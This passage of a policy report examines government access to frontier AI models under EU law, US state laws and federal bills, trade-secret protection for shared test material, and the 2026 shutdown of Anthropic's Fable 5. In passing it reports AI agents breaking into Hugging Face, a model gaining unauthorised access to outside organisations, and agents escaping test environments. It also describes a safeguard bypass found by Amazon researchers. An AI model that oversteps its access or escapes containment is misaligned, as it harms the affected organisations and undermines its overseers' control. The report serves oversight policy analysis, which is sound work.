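Article 92 doesn't specify what "technical means" covers, but the European Commission did in July 2026, in its rules for conducting evaluations. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can extend to all the access that the company's own employees have. No published American or British agreement provides for nearly as much.

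Two of the details address problems that voluntary testers also face. The Commission can specify how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle, so a company can't comply by providing a connection too slow to be useful. It can also require the company to turn off any logging of the testers' activity. This partly answers the objection that a developer hosting the tests could read secret questions, although the testers would have to trust that the logging was off.

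The rules on outside experts may cause more trouble. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically rule the expert out. The requirement is sensible, but the evaluators who know frontier models best have mostly learned about them by working with the companies. The developer can object to an appointment but can't veto it.

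A company could still refuse and pay the fine or leave the European market, because Articles 91 and 92 don't let officials enter an office and copy a model. A company with many European customers would probably find refusing too expensive and comply.

### When the powers began, and what the amendments changed

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The detailed rules on evaluations followed on 10 August.

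In between, the EU amended the act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, which led to headlines about a delayed AI Act, but it left the powers over general-purpose models on schedule. The Commission's consolidated text marks no change to Article 92, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, still gives the maximum fine as 3% or €15 million.

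The amendments added enforcement powers in new Articles 75a to 75d, but guides to the law disagree about whom these powers cover. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an explainer on an independent website, describes them as powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes them as powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Orrick's reading seems more likely, since the Commission already had powers over the models.

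The new powers include daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for as long as a breach continues. A developer that could afford a single fine would find these harder to ignore. At the maximum rate, the total would exceed 3% of annual turnover after 219 days.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office has used Article 91 but apparently not Article 92. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. They covered safety, security and model training, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

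OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted closer attention after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is one of the few documented cases in which a regulator could compare what companies offered with what it wanted, and then insist on the rest.

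The Commission has also threatened to go further. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In late November, however, it was still requesting information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories therefore probably knew of no evaluation under way, although the Commission could be conducting one privately.

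Staffing may be part of the reason. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, about a third as many as UK AISI has on its technical staff. The AI Office is also still working out how to use the deepest access that the Commission can legally demand. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders work within a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. Its questions include what the evaluators should see, what they may publish, and how to settle disputes.

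So far, Britain has gained more access through voluntary arrangements than the EU has through its law. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in spring 2026, UK AISI could test it while European authorities had very little insight into it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) that the EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission had no enforcement powers for most of that time and the cybersecurity agency is a separate body.

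### Models that are not on the market

The agent incidents exposed a gap in the act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that this exemption puts testing, and therefore the two incidents, outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of whether the act covers models that escape a test environment.

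The Commission could reasonably reply that the exemption wouldn't obviously apply if the agents ran on a model that was already on sale. A company with models on the European market also has to keep those models secure, and how it contains its agents is relevant to that. Under one of the act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

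These arguments are stronger for requesting documents than for requesting access. The AI Office can probably ask a company that sells in Europe how it isolates its tests, but it would have a much weaker case for demanding an unreleased model. Stan's August article describes a power to evaluate models before release, but Article 92 doesn't mention one, and the definition suggests that the power doesn't exist.

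The act also applies only to companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It would therefore not have covered Mythos 5.1 at launch.

### Outside evaluation under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the code gives developers a recognised way to meet their duties under the act, though they can choose another. Meta declined to sign it that summer.

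Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

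After release, the company should give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. UK AISI gets roughly the same access by asking for it. The evaluators don't have to be public officials, though, so a company can satisfy the code by hiring a private firm. The Commission receives a report on the results and may never get access to the model itself.

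The open letter to EU leaders objects that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check these claims, including those about computing power and test results. Article 92 would allow some of that checking if the AI Office used it.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of the state laws. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They have to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. The report must disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but developers don't have to involve any.

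The law requires the developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessment of risk from internal use of its models, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule the developer proposes. No other American law in force seems to give officials regular information on this subject. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary. If it underestimates how much its models speed up research, as METR suggested Anthropic's public report did, the state has no model access or internal data with which to check the estimate.

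Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it to California.

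New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and also requires published safety frameworks, but it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and, from 2028, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this is the first such requirement in any state. An auditor will presumably see internal records that California's officials don't. But an auditor isn't a government tester, and an annual audit could come many months after a dangerous model went into use.

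None of the three laws appears to let state officials test a model. A governor who read an alarming incident report could ask the company questions, and the attorney general could sue over a violation, but the state would need the company's consent or a court order to examine the model.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, telling the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. OpenAI wants federal rules to eventually replace the state ones. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, has suggested that several states first pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt as the national standard. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong.

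### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would go further than the states, but none had become law by early December 2026:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to an access law. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. A company that deployed a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.
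- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation before deployment too, as the Congressional Research Service mentions. However, its subject is discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, rather than hacking or weapons.
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, outlines transparency rules and security testing for frontier models.
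- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, puts its penalties at up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million, which a frontier developer could afford.

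The House also has a bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which 高 lists among the efforts to regulate frontier models.

All of these bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers, but a new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Amodei's plan

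*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines the most far-reaching recent proposal, a law that would regulate frontier developers, including his own company. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs, and the government could block training that it considered too risky. After building a much stronger model, a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

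The EU and state laws are weakest at handling models that a company never releases. Evaluators inside the labs would help because they could see these models. The waiting period would also give officials time to examine a model before the company uses it to help develop its successor, regardless of its release date.

The power to block training raises harder questions. A government can't stop a run it doesn't know about, so the law would have to require developers to give advance notice of large ones, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Officials would also have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, mainly from the behaviour of earlier ones. Amodei's plan is an outline rather than a bill, so Congress would have to decide how much evidence would justify a block and how quickly a court could review it.

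Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a small part of the plan. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. That is at most a quarter of the delay Amodei would impose on everyone, which suggests how long a company thinks it can wait while its rivals continue without a delay.

### Capture, speed and small firms

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The concern is reasonable because large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers and can wait two months, which a smaller rival may not be able to do. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which back open-weight models, have argued that early restrictions on models would leave the market to a few closed developers.

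But most of the costs in these laws fall on the largest companies. The state laws' main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and Amodei's plan targets frontier labs. The present voluntary system, with its secret framework, also favours incumbents. Capture is a more serious risk in the choice of evaluators. Inspectors have a reason to be lenient if the companies they inspect pick and pay them, so a law should leave that choice to somebody else. Google's proposal for an industry-supported, federally supervised body to check voluntary audits would need particular care on this point.

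The objection about small firms is stronger in Europe. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling is €15 million for every company with a turnover below €500 million. For a firm with a turnover of €50 million, that is 30% of its annual turnover. The Digital Omnibus tailored some penalties for smaller companies, but the change described in the explainer is to a different article. The Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum, and a small company that answers the Commission's letters faces little risk. Answering still costs money. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, writes that the first "simple" requests were more complicated than the name suggested.

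Critics are also right that legislation is slow. The EU adopted its act in 2024 but only gained the power to enforce it against model developers in 2026. By then, agents had broken out of tests that the act's definitions seem to exempt. The usual remedy is to put the power in the statute and the technical details in rules that officials can update, as the Commission did for evaluations. This helps with new kinds of testing, but only lawmakers can remove the research exemption.

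In May, Trump objected that a mandatory review could make America lose its lead. That objection is stronger against a fixed waiting period for every model than against a right of access that officials use only when they have grounds. The EU's law provides such a right of access, and the Commission can open an evaluation without delaying a launch.

| | Voluntary agreement | Disclosure law | Access law |
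|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | CAISI and UK AISI agreements | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
| Trigger | Usually a planned release, if the developer offers the model | A release, a reporting date or an incident | Insufficient information, or a suspected systemic risk |
| Depth | Often a version with fewer safeguards | Documents and summaries; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Up to everything an employee can access, including weights; apparently unused so far |
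| Deadline | None published | For incidents, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | The Commission sets one for each request |
| Sanction | None known | Up to $1 million for a first violation in New York | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal from the market |

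## How are trade secrets protected once the government has access?

Testers with deep access learn things that a developer keeps from its customers and rivals. American law does quite well at preventing publication of the documents a company hands over. It does much less to control what other agencies do with those documents, or to stop testers from taking what they learned to a competitor.

### What a developer could lose

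The weights are the most valuable item, because whoever copies them gets the result of a very expensive training run and can remove the safeguards. Training methods are easier to leak, because a tester can't memorise a model's weights but can remember that a certain mix of data worked, or that a promising technique failed after three months. Unreleased research can leak in the same way. Safeguard designs are useful to criminals as well as rivals. Release plans stay secret for only a few weeks, but a competitor that learns them in that time can launch first.

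A developer could lose its trade secrets in four main ways. An agency might publish them, perhaps in response to a records request. Another agency might use them for its own purposes. A competitor might learn them from a tester who changes jobs, or from advice that testers give it. An insider or a foreign intelligence service might steal them.

Use of a model by another agency is a realistic worry. Three days after the June 2026 order, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. An agency that receives a model for testing may therefore also want to use it in its own operations. The service also warns that companies in the 30-day review may face more probing questions about model architecture,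 training data and their own test results.

### The criminal law on leaks

The main American law against official leaks is the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*). Under the act, a federal employee commits a crime by disclosing a company's trade secrets, processes or operations in a way "not authorized by law". Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

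The Trade Secrets Act has several gaps. Other laws often authorise agencies to share information, so passing a document from CAISI to the Defense Department may be legal. The act covers company employees on certain official exchanges with an agency, but doesn't mention ordinary contractors. It applies to a person "being an officer or employee", which arguably excludes a tester who reveals a secret after leaving the government.

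The company also can't sue to enforce the act itself, as the Supreme Court decided in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). The company can still use the general law on agency decisions to ask a court to block a planned disclosure.

The Economic Espionage Act partly fills these gaps. Anyone who steals a trade secret faces up to 10 years in prison for commercial theft and up to 15 for theft that benefits a foreign government. But prosecution comes after the loss, and it is hard to prove that a former tester used a remembered secret rather than their own idea.

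### One document and one records request

Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, sends CAISI a 40-page description of the classifier that blocks dangerous biology questions. A reporter then files a Freedom of Information Act request with NIST for all its records on Larch's safeguards.

The request covers the document only if the agency has it. If CAISI's testers read it on Larch's computers and took no copy, the agency probably has nothing to release except the testers' notes.

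If CAISI has a copy, Larch's best protection is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. Courts disagree about how broadly to define a trade secret, but the disagreement rarely matters because a safeguard design would also count as commercial information.

The Supreme Court interpreted "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much food-stamp money each participating shop received. The lower courts ordered the release because the Agriculture Department couldn't show that disclosure would cause the shops substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected the requirement to show such harm and gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret.

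The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains how agencies should apply the decision. CAISI would consider whether Larch normally keeps such designs private and whether the government gave some assurance of secrecy. The assurance can be implied, for example by a long history of protecting similar records. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether an assurance is necessary, and several courts have not required one since, according to the legal news page *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*.

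Larch would probably pass both tests. CAISI would ask Larch for its views, and the company could explain that only a few employees can open the file. But it couldn't claim confidentiality for details it had already published in a system card.

CAISI would also have to consider the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 (Castellano, 2022). To withhold a record under Exemption 4, an agency generally has to foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits the release. Such harm is easy to show for a design that criminals could use to get around the classifier.

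CAISI would still have to release any part it could reasonably separate from the rest. The reporter might get the title, the date and the number of pages. If CAISI planned to release more, Larch could go to court before the release.

The 2019 decision probably made less difference here than it might seem, because the federal appeals court in Washington had since 1992 protected information that companies submitted voluntarily and didn't customarily publish. The 2019 decision matters more for information that companies have to submit, so it would become more important if Congress passed a law requiring access.

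CAISI's own report on the classifier is harder to keep secret under Exemption 4, because the findings are the government's work. CAISI could remove passages that reveal Larch's design, but it would need another reason to withhold the rest, such as classification or the protection of internal deliberations.

A cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between federal laboratories and outside partners, would give Larch more protection. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the government can't disclose confidential information its partner supplied. It can also withhold results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company produced them alone. CAISI has such an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software. The texts of its agreements with the frontier developers are secret, so it is unclear whether they are of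 this type.

### How a real request went

The Protect Democracy Project's requests for records on the June review show how slow the process can be. The group's lawyer describes the first weeks in a court filing (El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*). The group wrote to four agencies on 7 August. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days. The White House science office wouldn't accept a request sent as an attachment. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau hadn't acknowledged theirs by 1 September, when the group sued. The government refused the requests on 30 October, 12 weeks after the group sent them.

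For the 28 records about trusted partners, the government relied on Exemption 4, classification, and a separate exemption for information that another statute protects. Bot Mutiny identifies that statute as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share information about cyber threats and defences by promising to keep it out of public records. A customer list isn't obviously information about threats or defences, so a court might reject this ground.

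The 2015 act is also temporary. It was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, and El-Mallawany cited a bill that would extend it to 11 December. Information that companies had already shared would stay protected after a lapse, but they would have less reason to share anything new.

### When a broken promise costs the government money

A company whose trade secrets the government uses or publishes might also claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The leading case on how this rule applies to trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

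Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data to get its pesticides registered. The Environmental Protection Agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and publish some of it. The court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but Monsanto's claim depended on what protection the law provided when the company submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
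|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the government didn't pay for the loss |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection, with openness about safety data | No, if the agency followed the new rules |

Monsanto argued that the Trade Secrets Act had protected its earliest data. The majority disagreed, because the act punishes unauthorised leaks but doesn't guarantee confidentiality. Justice O'Connor would have accepted the argument, according to ELR's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* The court also held that the lower court had been wrong to block the agency from using the data, and that Monsanto should seek payment afterwards.

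AI developers should therefore get an explicit promise that covers use as well as publication before handing anything over. In *Monsanto*, one of the main complaints was that the agency used the company's data to help its rivals get their own products approved. Similarly, CAISI could learn a technique from Larch's classifier and recommend it to a competitor without publishing anything.

The comparison with Monsanto isn't exact. The promise to Monsanto was in a statute, so a promise in a non-binding memorandum might count for less. But the court stressed that companies got a valuable registration in return for their later data. A developer that volunteers a model to CAISI gets no licence, so it is harder to argue that it accepted the risk in exchange for a benefit. Compensation would also do little to help a company if criminals were already sharing its safeguard design.

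Kapczynski, writing in the *UC Davis Law Review*, criticises the use of property rights to resist disclosure. Older Supreme Court cases rejected trade-secret claims that conflicted with the public's right to know, and many ordinary rules on product information depend on that principle. Even under *Monsanto*, Congress could probably require developers to publish safety results if the rule served a legitimate purpose and developers knew about it before submitting their data.

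### The terms in the June order and in European law

Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, makes the government's 30-day access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order doesn't define any of them. The requirement on use may matter most to developers, because it could prevent an agency from keeping a test model for its own hacking operations.

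A developer can't enforce these terms through the order itself, because under a standard clause in Section 5 the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The developer would need a separate contract, and it is unknown whether the secret framework provides for one.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the act, to protect trade secrets and source code. The requirement also covers the outside experts whom the Commission appoints to test models. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They must secure it properly and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

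Article 78 allows some disclosure. It preserves exceptions in EU trade-secret law for press freedom and for whistleblowers who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Where necessary, the Commission can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has an agreement with them that protects the information adequately.

Under the EU's general law on access to documents, the Commission can refuse to release a document if doing so would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Britain's freedom of information law has a similar balancing test for commercial interests, though a separate exemption covers information that the government received in confidence. Exemption 4 of the American law has no public interest test, so the reporter in Larch's case couldn't win by showing that the classifier protected millions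 of people.

### Practical protections

Legal remedies mostly come too late to protect a secret, so developers have good reason to care about how the testers work. Each precaution the testers take hinders the testing in some way.

| Measure | What it helps prevent | What the testers may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on the developer's machines | Theft from government computers | Private test questions, and access that the company can't cut off |
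| Staff with security clearances | Infiltration by foreign agents | Months of waiting, and experts who can't get a clearance |
| Separate teams for each company | Ideas reaching a competitor through the testers' advice | Comparisons between companies |
| Logs of who opened which files | Leaks that nobody can trace | Little, unless the company can read the logs |
| Deletion after the test | Later theft or misuse | The ability to repeat an old test |
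| A waiting period before joining a rival | A tester taking secrets to a new employer | Recruits who want to return to industry |

Storing model weights on government computers creates a real risk of theft. Suspected Russian hackers broke into the Treasury and the Commerce Department in 2020. But keeping the only copies at the company doesn't make them safe either, because insiders can steal them. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing files about the company's AI chips and software.

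Software may reduce the conflict between protecting trade secrets and examining a model in depth. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's information and the data that other parties contribute. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets an outsider send code to run where the data is kept and receive only the approved results. This could help with routine tests, but seeking approval for each step would slow down an investigator who is following up one odd result after another.

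Having a separate team for each developer is probably the precaution that would most hamper a small body like CAISI. Much of a government tester's value comes from seeing several companies' models. If one team finds a weakness in Larch's safeguards, the public would benefit if another team checked its rivals for the same flaw. A sensible compromise would be to use separate teams to read safeguard designs and training methods, but let all staff share test methods and knowledge of general types of weakness.

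If CAISI deletes a model or the records of a test, nobody can later check whether a disputed finding was right. Federal records law also restricts what agencies may destroy, so an agreement to delete everything might be unlawful. It would be easier to return or delete the company's material and keep the test results.

Job changes are the hardest risk to control because both testing institutes recruit from the companies they test. The general US ethics law mainly limits former officials' attempts to influence the government, and doesn't stop a tester from joining a rival lab. A short waiting period might be reasonable for staff who have seen training methods or safeguard designs, but a long one for all staff would drive away the best testers.

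The simplest way for the government to protect a trade secret is not to collect it. For example, a tester can measure how often a classifier fails without learning how the company trained it. But testers don't always know beforehand what information they will need, so strictly limiting them to what is necessary could give the company too much control over the investigation.

### What secrecy costs the public

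Rules that protect a company's designs can also hide its model's poor test results. Since *Argus Leader*, agencies have not had to prove substantial competitive harm to use Exemption 4, which makes it easier to withhold information that is merely embarrassing. The 2016 requirement that agencies foresee harm from disclosure offers some protection, but courts have disagreed about what counts as harm under Exemption 4.

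The public also loses out when the government withholds records for reasons that have little to do with trade secrets. According to Bot Mutiny, the government withheld the framework itself under the exemptions for classified material, statutory secrecy and internal deliberations, not Exemption 4. The government identified only one record on the legal authority for the scheme, a draft executive order from May, and withheld that too. It may have a case for keeping its lawyers' advice private, but the legal basis for a government programme is not a trade secret.

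Secrecy about criteria and participants makes it harder for outsiders to rule out favouritism. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report on Trump's close interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. The group worries that donations could affect which AI companies get favourable treatment, but it offers no evidence that this has happened.

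Jake Taylor, whom El-Mallawany describes as CAISI's founding director, argued in August 2026 that the government should establish public, standardised testing tools. In El-Mallawany's summary, Taylor thinks the benefit of trusted, independent standards outweighs any risk from disclosure. This claim seems too strong for the classified hacking test, but more persuasive for general methods, such as how to count successes or how long to let a model work on a task.

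### What officials could publish

Officials could publish much about a test without revealing how the company built its model. They could report the model version, the test dates and the testers' access, which readers need to judge a result. They could also report whether the model passed, which requests for information the company refused, and whether it fixed any problems the test found. Few of these facts would help a competitor build a model.

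Much of the remaining risk goes away if the report is published after the model's release and after the company has fixed any flaws the report describes. It then can't reveal launch plans, and it gives attackers less to exploit. In September 2025, NIST pointed readers to posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described specific security improvements that had followed government testing (NIST, 2025). A fixed publication date would help prevent a company from delaying a report indefinitely by leaving a flaw in place.

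Combining results from several companies protects each one less well than in most industries, because so few developers have agreements. A statement that one unreleased model had failed a biological test in March could be enough for rivals to guess whose it was. A yearly total would be safer but less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular product.

Some results should stay secret, including working attacks, details of a classifier's weak points and the missing steps of a weapon design. Accountability for these doesn't require publication. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions don't entitle agencies to withhold records from Congress, so a committee could ask to read a full test report in a secure room. The Commerce Department's inspector general could also check whether CAISI's public summaries matched its private findings.

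## Does voluntary access hold in a crisis?

Five episodes in 2026 tested the relationship between the US government and the leading developers. An access arrangement fails when officials need to examine something and can't. If they have examined it but can't agree with the developer on how dangerous it is or what to do, coordination or trust has failed, and more access might not have helped.

### Testing before the release of Fable 5

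Officials had doubts about Anthropic's judgement before they worried about Fable 5. In April, the company restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how this programme, Project Glasswing, began with 12 American partners and added about 40 American software companies in consultation with security agencies. Anthropic then gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, which they approved.

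The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which other reports named as the firm, denied any link with China. The Post reported that the episode damaged trust and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

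Pre-launch testing seems to have gone normally. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes weeks of work in which the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

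A company source told Axios that Anthropic had also informed the government several times when it planned to release the model, and that officials did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Dawn reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. No official seems to have confirmed this. The June executive order contains no approval procedure, so each side could sincerely remember the same conversation differently.

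### From a warning to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and Mythos 5 had fewer.

Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, promptly told the company. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June.

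Accounts differ on why he did so. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up on a call arranged for something else, and that White House officials encouraged Jassy to contact Bessent. A source in Politico's report *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says Amazon was answering an administration request for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

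On Friday morning, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met with other officials. A White House official told Politico that they had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof".

Officials first asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon Eastern time, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes, according to a person close to the company. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. In three calls with senior officials, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to withdraw the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's export-control letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users worldwide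 had lost access.

According to Spencer Fane, the 90-minute deadline came in the letter. The more detailed accounts place it in the earlier call, and Anthropic describes the letter as taking effect immediately, so the deadline had probably expired almost three hours before the letter came.

The two sides also disagree about whether the company had a choice. A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort" after officials had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic replied that there had been no begging or asking, just a deadline. Presidential adviser David Sacks gave a third version, summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), in which officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and he refused. These accounts are partly compatible. Officials may have thought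 they were making a request, but with a 90-minute limit it would have sounded to the company like an order.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argued that Amazon's result gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, it found that the weaker models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that exploited one of them. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end.

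These tests show that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but the same bypass might also have helped with harder ones that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got requests of this kind through, but didn't unlock the dangerous abilities that the classifiers were meant to block.

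Officials may have known something Anthropic didn't. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials never raised the subject with it. A well-founded suspicion would make the hurry much easier to understand, but hiding it from Anthropic would have made it harder for the company to judge the risk.

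Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence before the shutdown and had to infer which report had caused it. The government had been able to test Anthropic's model for weeks, but Anthropic couldn't see the government's reasons for blocking it. Access agreements normally cover information going from the company to the government, but here the company also needed information from the government.

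### Eighteen days of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The talks then resumed, and Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick while Amodei stayed away. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks as saying that this reduced friction. If changing the negotiator helped to resolve a dispute about a technical flaw, the dispute was probably partly about trust.

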